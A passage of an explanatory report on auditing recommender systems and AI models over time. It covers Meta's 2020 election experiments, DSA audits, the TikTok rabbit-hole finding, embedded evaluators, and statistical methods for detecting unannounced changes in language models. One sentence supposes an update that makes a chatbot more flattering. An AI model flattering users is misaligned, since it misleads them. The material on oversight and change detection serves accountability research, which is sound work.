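These audits don't measure how many real people receive feeds like those of the simulated users. In the sample used by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, only 1.12% of viewing histories belonged to the mostly far-right group, while about 66% were almost entirely centrist. If far-right recommendations rose by 20 percentage points for the far-right group alone, the average over all histories would rise by 0.22 points, but an audit with one far-right account and one centrist account would find the 20-point rise in half of its feeds.

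Simulated users are usually simpler than real ones. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location over ten days. It used new accounts with a single interest each, whereas real teenagers have several interests and often a long history on the app. Researchers can use such accounts to learn what TikTok recommends under those conditions. To estimate what teenagers see, they would also need to know how common each kind of history is, which they can learn only from real users or from TikTok.

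## Outside research with real users and company data

The most ambitious attempt so far to study what real people see was a partnership between Meta and academics during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics helped design experiments on the live feeds of consenting users, but Facebook kept changing its ranking while the experiments ran.

### The chronological feed experiment

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), one of the project's papers, describes how the partnership worked. Two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led an academic team of 17. Meta covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics for taking part. The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and academics had the final say over each paper. Meta's staff collected the platform data and did much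 of the initial analysis. The company could request changes to protect privacy or meet its legal duties, but it could not block a paper because of its findings.

The journal *Science* published the project's best-known experiment, which Guess and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of Facebook users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed. The first group spent much less time on Facebook. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that users with the chronological feed saw almost half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, as a share of their feeds. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation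 or knowledge.

### A control group whose feed kept changing

Before the election, Facebook had prepared 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary emergency changes to slow the spread of harmful content. It introduced many of them during the experiment, and they altered the ranked feed that served as the control. The timeline by González-Bailón and colleagues includes these examples:

| Period in 2020 | Some of Facebook's changes |
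|---|---|
| 24 September to 8 October | Stopped recommending groups created in the previous 21 days |
| 9 October to 4 November | Slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites; demoted political videos from low-quality news pages |
| 5 to 29 November | Demoted claims of voter fraud and posts by people who repeatedly shared misinformation; raised high-quality news and lowered low-quality news |
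| 30 November to 23 December | Withdrew these and many other measures |

Some changes were accidents. On 8 December an employee noted that Facebook had switched off three measures too early. The company left them off, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious". In early November, a separate system that deleted or restricted high-profile posts for breaking the rules had failed, and engineers did not realise this until mid-January. By then it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts.

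Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated the effect of the emergency measures. They used a different dataset from Meta to count how often users saw links to trustworthy and untrustworthy news sites. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

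A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59.1. Suppose the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them it would have been

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

The ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of the published 41%. If the measures lowered the share only from 3 November, and so for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure would be about 32%.

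These numbers are only a guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from comparing different months, and a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The measures probably also reduced untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, since people in that group saw posts from friends who still had the ranked feed.

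The experiment was randomised, so it is good evidence about those three months. It can't show how a chronological feed would compare with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, without the emergency measures. A drug trial would have a similar problem if the manufacturer improved the comparison drug halfway through.

Researchers on the project also lacked a full record of the changes. González-Bailón and colleagues asked Meta for details of the emergency measures, but Meta declined, saying the measures might work less well in future if the details became public. The researchers therefore pieced together their timeline from a leaked congressional memo, BuzzFeed's reporting and a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

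Their own data suggest that the timeline is incomplete. In July 2020, posts that had at least 100 reshares and that fact-checkers had rated false received about 50 million views a day. Just before the election, such posts received almost none. Much of this drop came before the known measures began. Views jumped the day after the election, then fell again. In December, as Facebook withdrew the measures, the number of widely shared false posts rose about tenfold. The researchers think Facebook was tightening its moderation well before the election, but they could not prove it. If they are right, even the summer of 2020 is a poor guide to what an ordinary month looks like.

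### The replies to the criticism

*Science* published the criticism in September 2024, together with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the researchers agreed that readers should not apply their results to ranking systems used at other times. They noted that they had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and they stood by their overall conclusions.

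Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said the paper did not warrant a correction. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, he wanted people who cited the paper before the 2024 election to know about the concerns. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures and had no control over the paper's conclusions. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had publicly announced a change to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed it widely.

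Thorp was probably right not to require a correction, because the paper accurately reported a comparison with the feed as it was at the time. But the researchers also concluded more broadly that "social media algorithms may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation. An experiment with one company's feed during an exceptional three months is weak evidence about social media algorithms in general.

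Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the scientists registered their plans in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows when a study will take place could improve its feed for the study. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this in 2020, and the election gave it an obvious separate reason to change its feed. The computer scientist Bryson (2024) argues that such experiments should be pilots for constant monitoring, because a company can always change a digital product after researchers have tested it.

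The project's later results have the same limitation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting some users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney objects that the control group's feed was already unusually clean (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Researchers could not easily repeat it in the United States today, because it relied on fact-checkers' ratings to identify untrustworthy sources, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025.

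### Data supplied by the company

Bagchi and colleagues took their 24% figure from Facebook's URLs dataset, which counts the views, clicks and shares of widely shared links. Facebook built it so that academics could study the platform without joining a project like the election study. From February 2020, Facebook accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, who made up roughly half of its US users (Allen, 2022).

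Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sites supply 8% of the news views of politically active users and 2% of everyone else's. If both groups see the same amount of news, the true average is 5%, but the faulty data would show 8%. Researchers would also miss any ranking change that affected only the less political half.

Facebook announced the error in September 2021, about 19 months after it had released the faulty data. The Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto had found it first, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget reported that the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook had published that August. Without this second set of figures, outsiders could not have found the error. Gary King, a Harvard professor who helped run the data-sharing programme, said that dozens of papers had relied on the data, according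 to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Bagchi and colleagues noted that, by September 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so researchers could not use it to study more recent changes.

CrowdTangle, a search tool owned by Meta, was quicker and easier to use. It showed journalists and researchers which public posts were gaining likes, comments and shares, but not how many people had viewed them. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most commercial newsrooms.

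Even an open research tool can give misleading results over time. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok have repeatedly revised what they count as publicly accessible data, and that they don't explain why a post is missing. If angry posts become rarer in such data, the feed may have improved, or the company may have stopped supplying some of them. Meta and TikTok publish dated change logs for these research tools, but not for their feeds.

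Outsiders with a long, consistent record can look for sudden changes without knowing the ranking rules. Talaga and colleagues studied news on Facebook with a statistical method that divides a series wherever its level or trend shifts. They found 11 such breaks between 2016 and early 2025 and compared them with a list of Facebook's announcements. Matching dates are weak evidence by themselves, because the full list has 399 entries, about one every eight days, so almost any break would fall close to one. Their comparison with pages unrelated to news is stronger evidence, because a general drop in activity on Facebook would have reduced reactions to those pages too.

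### Data from users

Users can also donate their data, giving researchers their own records, often downloaded from the platform. These records can cover the period before anyone suspected a problem, which new simulated accounts can't do. But platforms decide what the downloads contain and can change their format. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a system for handling donated data, and treats adapting to such changes as a permanent part of the work.

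Software in the user's browser can record the feed itself. In 2020 The Markup, a US news organisation, began paying a national panel of Facebook users to install an application called Citizen Browser, which captured their feeds and the groups Facebook recommended to them. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, but The Markup reported in January 2021 that its panel was still receiving such recommendations. Facebook blamed technical problems.

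This kind of monitoring works only while the software can read the platform's pages. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and other New York University researchers, who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said they had broken its privacy rules. The next month The Markup reported that changes to the code of Facebook's pages were disrupting automated collection, including The Markup's own. Facebook denied making the changes for that purpose.

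Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied YouTube in a similar way. In its 2021 study, volunteers used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching, and YouTube had recommended 71% of those videos. That figure is weak evidence against the recommendations, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that they accounted for about 70% of viewing time. Mozilla's more informative finding was that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret recommended videos than ones they had searched for.

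Mozilla's 2022 study gave 22,722 people a button to reject a video and randomly varied which signal the button sent to YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 11% for "Not interested". These percentages describe only YouTube as it was then, so someone would have to repeat the test to learn whether the buttons have improved.

### Published ranking code

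Soon after Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, people reading the code found labels that sorted authors into Democrats, Republicans, "power users" and Elon Musk. Twitter said it used these labels only for internal statistics, and it removed them from the published code. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the labels from the feed alone.

However, researchers would also need the trained parameters to reproduce a feed. Suppose the published weight of a reply is 5, and the model estimates a 1% chance that a user will reply to a post. This prediction adds 0.05 to the post's score. If retraining raises the estimate to 2%, it adds 0.10, even though the published code and weights haven't changed. The miniature model and the weights that X released in 2026 can help researchers decide what to test, but researchers still need records from real feeds to find out what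 changed.

### Re-ranking feeds without the company's help

Researchers no longer need a platform's cooperation to run experiments on real users' feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items and sent them to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts, and the participant saw the result in place of the original feed.

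The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the researchers analysed data from 9,386 people in the United States. The team randomly assigned them to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts and comments up, and one of them also moved toxic ones down. Another two replaced some political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with different political leanings.

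Across all five alternatives, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person by about one percentile. The measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other side. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of about 0.6 points a year over recent decades.

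Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly if they received the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes. The experiment found no effects on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The drop in polarisation is only modest evidence, because it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the outcomes had changed and they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. But an earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which re-ranked feeds on X for ten days, found a similar shift of 2.1 points. The result is also closer to the findings of Meta's 2020 project than it first appears. Iyer reports that in one of that project's experiments, people who left Facebook for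 six weeks became less polarised by 0.031 standard deviations, but the researchers did not count this as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested.

This method does not keep the control feed constant either. The control group saw whatever Facebook, Reddit and X served, and the other groups' feeds started from the same material. In January 2025, as the final survey approached, Meta stopped limiting the reach of political posts. But the extension saved the 196 million items that participants saw in their ranked feeds, which gave Stray and colleagues a record that outside researchers usually lack. Researchers can use it to check week by week whether the control group's feed changed, even if the platforms announce nothing.

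The data cover only computer use, although most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 62% of those were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison between groups is probably sound, but the participants are not a cross-section of users. Like a company's holdout, the experiment could not measure how creators and politicians would adapt if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone.

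## Legal audits and evaluators inside companies

The academics in the 2020 election study worked with Meta but could not get a full record of its emergency changes to the feed. A regulator with legal powers can demand such a record. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order the largest platforms and search engines to hand over data and explain how they design and test their recommender systems. The law's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

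### What the DSA requires of a changing feed

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2022), requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors and people's mental well-being. The companies must also assess them "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

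A chatbot added to a social network is plainly a new functionality. The weight of a comment fits the word less well, and the parameters that change every minute during retraining hardly fit it at all. Even if every change counted as a functionality, the company would have to expect a critical impact from that one change. Suppose a company makes 140 changes in a year, and each raises the share of harmful posts by 0.5% of its current level. By the end of the year the share has doubled:

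1.005¹⁴⁰ ≈ 2

No single change had a critical impact, so on a narrow reading of the law the company never had to do an extra assessment. The Commission could argue that a planned series of changes is one deployment, but that argument would not work for retraining, because nobody plans the individual changes.

The Commission has used the clause against X, but over a visible new feature. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had sent it a special risk assessment before adding the functions of Grok, X's language model, to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, but EUbusiness reported that this part of the case concerns the general duty to assess the risks of recommender systems. The Commission did not accuse X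 of replacing its ranking model without an advance assessment.

That leaves the yearly assessment to catch gradual change, which it can do if a company measures the same harms in the same way each year. The text of the law published by the Council of the European Union requires companies to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The article that sets this requirement does not mention model snapshots or old ranking weights, so a regulator who doubts last year's figures may be unable to check them by running the recommender system as it was then.

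Each company must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain anything they could not check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 20 October 2023 makes each audit start where the previous one ended, so that together they cover the whole year. Some platforms had asked during drafting for audits of a single point in time. The regulation mentions the "recurrent updates" of personalised algorithms and recommends tests on live systems. One weakness is that auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks the company itself uses.

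Researchers can apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers" with access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and time frame they request. The company then has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the objection.

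This is too slow for an early warning, but it could help researchers explain a change months later. For example, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah could not check the sudden rise of local Republican pages against the dates when Facebook changed its weights. Researchers who found a similar jump in a European country could now ask for those dates, although the company might well call them a trade secret.

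### The first audit reports

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied how auditors applied the rules the first time. They read the public versions of four reports, about 180 pages in all, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors had checked the same duties:

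| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that users could easily find and change the option | Could not determine whether the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, without accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of a Commission investigation |
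| Allow no advertisement targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers' contracts make them responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

For the first duty, Meta's auditors checked the menu, while YouTube's auditors checked the recommendations themselves. Only checking the recommendations can reveal a button that does nothing, but YouTube's auditors did not report how much the recommendations changed. The Facebook and Instagram reports had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the apps differ in their users and in how people use them.

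KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to TikTok's recommender. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If regulators and journalists look only at these conclusions, companies will have a reason to prefer less candid auditors.

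The auditors used methods from financial auditing. They inspected documents, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers and repeated some of the checks themselves. These methods suit a company's accounts, where a rule that two managers must approve every large payment will normally keep working until someone changes it. But a feed's "not interested" button can work in March and fail in May because the ranking model has been retrained, even though nobody has changed the button.

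Suppose the button fails for 30 days in a year, and an auditor tests it on five days chosen at random. The chance that all five tests miss the failure is

(335 ÷ 365)⁵ ≈ 65%

An automatic test every week would run at least four times during the failure.

Solarova and colleagues think better procedures cannot fix this weakness of traditional audits. They want auditors to add simulated users that run for weeks or months. KPMG's explanation suggests a narrower problem, a lack of evidence about past changes. TikTok could reduce this problem by logging every change and keeping daily snapshots like Monolith's. Auditors could then pick dates from the past year and run the same test on the snapshot from each.

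Simulated users can also mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues suggest simulating users aged 14 to 17 and users aged 18 to 25 for 20 days and counting the personalised advertisements each group sees. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the younger group does not see significantly fewer. But a test with too few simulated users often misses a real difference, so a platform that obeys the law could fail. A platform that personalised advertisements for nobody would also fail.

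The study is also limited, because the confidential versions of the reports may describe more thorough tests, and later audits may have improved.

### The TikTok finding

The Commission can also investigate a feed itself. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA in both assessing and reducing the risks of its For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them.

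*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the harm they alleged comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" technique, which should vary the feed, was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An auditor who pressed the button once and checked only the next few videos could have missed that its effect wore off.

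One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission could do without that access because it was judging how the feed affected users and did not have to prove that the feed had become worse or identify the change responsible.

TikTok had recognised the danger of repeated videos in its 2025 risk assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains why the assessment's evidence was weak. TikTok rated the danger as part of a broad category that also covered long hours of use and users comparing themselves with others. It rated the category's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number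 of removals cannot show whether dispersion works.

TikTok could have measured the effect by comparing users with and without dispersion, much as it did in its US test. TikTok also does not state in the assessment how much repetition it allows. It wrote that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so it can loosen the safeguard without outsiders noticing.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual global revenue.

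The Commission's evidence seems to be enough to show that the feed can repeat harmful themes and that TikTok's tools do little to stop it. Officials have not said how many users receive such feeds. They also keep their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so independent researchers cannot repeat the tests. They spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, and TikTok may argue that its feed has changed since they tested it. The Commission would then have to test it again.

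### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the same strict duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce the risks of its service, including harm to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

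The first audit report may take much longer. The audit period starts when the duties begin to apply, and the auditors have a year from then to finish, so their report could arrive as late as January 2028. OpenAI would then have up to three months to publish it, and the public might not read about ChatGPT's behaviour in early 2027 until the spring of 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved.

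It is also unclear whether the duties cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The *Digital Services Act* defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and counts only users who have submitted a query and seen indexed information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts ChatGPT's search users in the EU at 159.1 million, only part of its total users there. Many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging.

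They argue that OpenAI may have to assess even conversations without a web search, because the law covers risks from a service's "related systems". This is reasonable if the same model answers with and without search, since an update that made the model more flattering could affect its search answers too. Nobody has yet tested the argument in a case. If it fails, OpenAI would not have to assess a change under these rules if it affected only conversations without a web search.

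Researchers will gain a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this will probably help them little because most conversations are private. Access for vetted researchers looks more useful. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses it to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

### When a changed model needs a new report

The DSA regulates services, but lawmakers have also written rules for AI models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish reports on them.

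| Rule | When a company must assess or report again | Who first decides whether a change counts |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Every year, and before deploying a functionality likely to have a critical impact | The company |
| EU code of practice | When the developer has good reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | The developer |
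| California's SB 53 | When the developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | The developer, which must explain its method in a published safety framework if it is large |

The code is best at handling gradual change, in which many small updates can together undermine a safety case that no single update would. Its six-month rule also covers changes that the developer did not think important, although a developer can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed or has stayed similarly safe. If the developer deliberately makes a change that requires a new assessment, it must complete the assessment before releasing the change.

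Under SB 53, whether a developer must publish a new report can depend on which earlier version it uses for comparison. Suppose it treats a 20% rise on some test of risk as substantial and releases a series of updates that each raise the result by 3%. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to publish a new report, but if it compares each with the last version it reported on, the seventh update requires one because the increases compound to about 23%.

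A developer could also argue that a new system prompt leaves the model itself unmodified, even if the chatbot behaves very differently. The code mainly covers severe risks, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but a developer may not think a somewhat more flattering chatbot comes close to that.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

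Two AI companies have let outside evaluators work in-house. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

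In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own results. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months have an advantage over an auditor who reviews the year afterwards, because they can ask about an update in the week of its release, while the engineers remember why they made it and the previous version is still available. But they will notice small changes to a deployed chatbot only if their agreement covers such changes. A group that studies whether the next model could carry out cyberattacks may never see the record of changes to the current model's system prompt. Meta's academic partners in 2020 also lacked a record of changes.

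The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

Redactions and delays matter more if a company updates its models often. If OpenAI treated the date of an update as confidential, users could not tell whether a published problem affected the chatbot they had used. A group that found a fault in March and published it in June might be describing a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

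## Detecting unannounced changes in language models

When a company keeps the date of an update secret, outsiders can sometimes work it out by sending the model the same questions repeatedly until the answers change. The best-known early study of this kind compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and its results led to a dispute over whether the newer version was worse or only different.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

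Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At first they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The March version of GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of them as prime and the June version only 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected OpenAI of weakening GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and these figures seemed to confirm their suspicion.

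A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test with only prime numbers, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They instead tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites and that only the default guess had changed.

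They explained this by separating capability from behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in a main training run that lasts months and that the company does not repeat. The company regularly fine-tunes the model afterwards, and this cheaper training affects which of those capabilities the model uses in its answers.

Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites:

| | Correct in March 2023 | Correct in June 2023 |
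|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was about the same as random guessing. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason first, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to four.

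The March score of 84% and Narayanan and Kapoor's apparently contradictory result are probably both right, because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and the March version could recognise many of these, such as even numbers and multiples of five. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases, and the March version mostly guessed at the harder ones that remained. By June, the same prompt no longer got the model to recognise even the easy composites. Another prompt might have worked, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working.

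Willison (2023), a programmer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Even so, researchers could easily compare the two versions of GPT-4, because OpenAI had dated both and still offered them. After an unannounced change, outsiders can compare the new model only with answers they happened to save from the old one.

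### Detecting a change and judging it

A tester can detect a change just by showing that the model answers differently from before, but judging the change also requires a standard for deciding which answers are better.

Chen and colleagues measured both GPT-4's accuracy and the share of its answers that changed. In one task, GPT-4 had to count the numbers in a given range that have a certain mathematical property. Its accuracy fell 48 points, from 83.6% to 35.2%, but 67.6% of its final answers changed. Some of the changes therefore replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a wrong one, and the accuracy score alone would not have revealed them.

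A tester who tracks only one score can miss a large change in a system. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Detection is easier to automate than evaluation because it doesn't require agreement on what a good answer is. A detector that uses few resources can run all the time and alert people when a slower, more resource-intensive evaluation is worthwhile.

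### Comparing scores and comparing answers

The simplest way to look for changes is to repeat a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, but this quickly becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chance also limits which changes a benchmark can detect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two runs of the unchanged model will differ by more than about 11 percentage points one time in twenty, so a real drop of five points could easily look like noise. Testers can reduce the noise by asking each question many times, but this costs more.

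Model equality testing, a method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, compares the answers themselves without marking them. The tester sends the same prompts to a model on two occasions, collects several answers each time, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. The measure of change is

difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

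Suppose two old answers agree at 40% of positions on average, as do two new ones, while an old and a new answer agree at 30%. The difference is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20. For an unchanged model, it would be close to zero.

The method can also compare two companies' versions of the same model. This is especially useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the tester can run an original copy as the reference.

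### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model chooses a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. These log probabilities show how likely the alternatives were compared with the chosen token, which can't be determined from the chosen token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers to detect changes by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. This works because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's parameters, which shifts its predictions even for a prompt unrelated to the change.

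The log probabilities also vary slightly when the model has not changed. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix affects the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different machines. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average each token's log probability for each period, and calculate

S = (sum of the absolute differences between the two averages for each token) ÷ (number of tokens)

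If a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest value in that response.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each month. A log probability of −0.50 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, and −1.20 to about 30%.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello", January | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
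| "Hello", February | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| "It", January | −1.20 | −1.18 | −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| "It", February | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "It", so S = (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large. If the model has not changed, the labels "January" and "February" mean nothing, and shuffling them should often give a similar value of S. Eight requests can carry the two labels in 70 different ways, with four of each. Only two of these give an S of 0.15 or more, the real labelling and its mirror image. The p-value is

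p = 2 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.03

This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester would conclude that something had changed. With only three requests a month, there would be 20 labellings, and p could not fall below 2 ÷ 20 = 10%, however large the change. With many requests, there are too many labellings to try, so the test uses a random sample of them.

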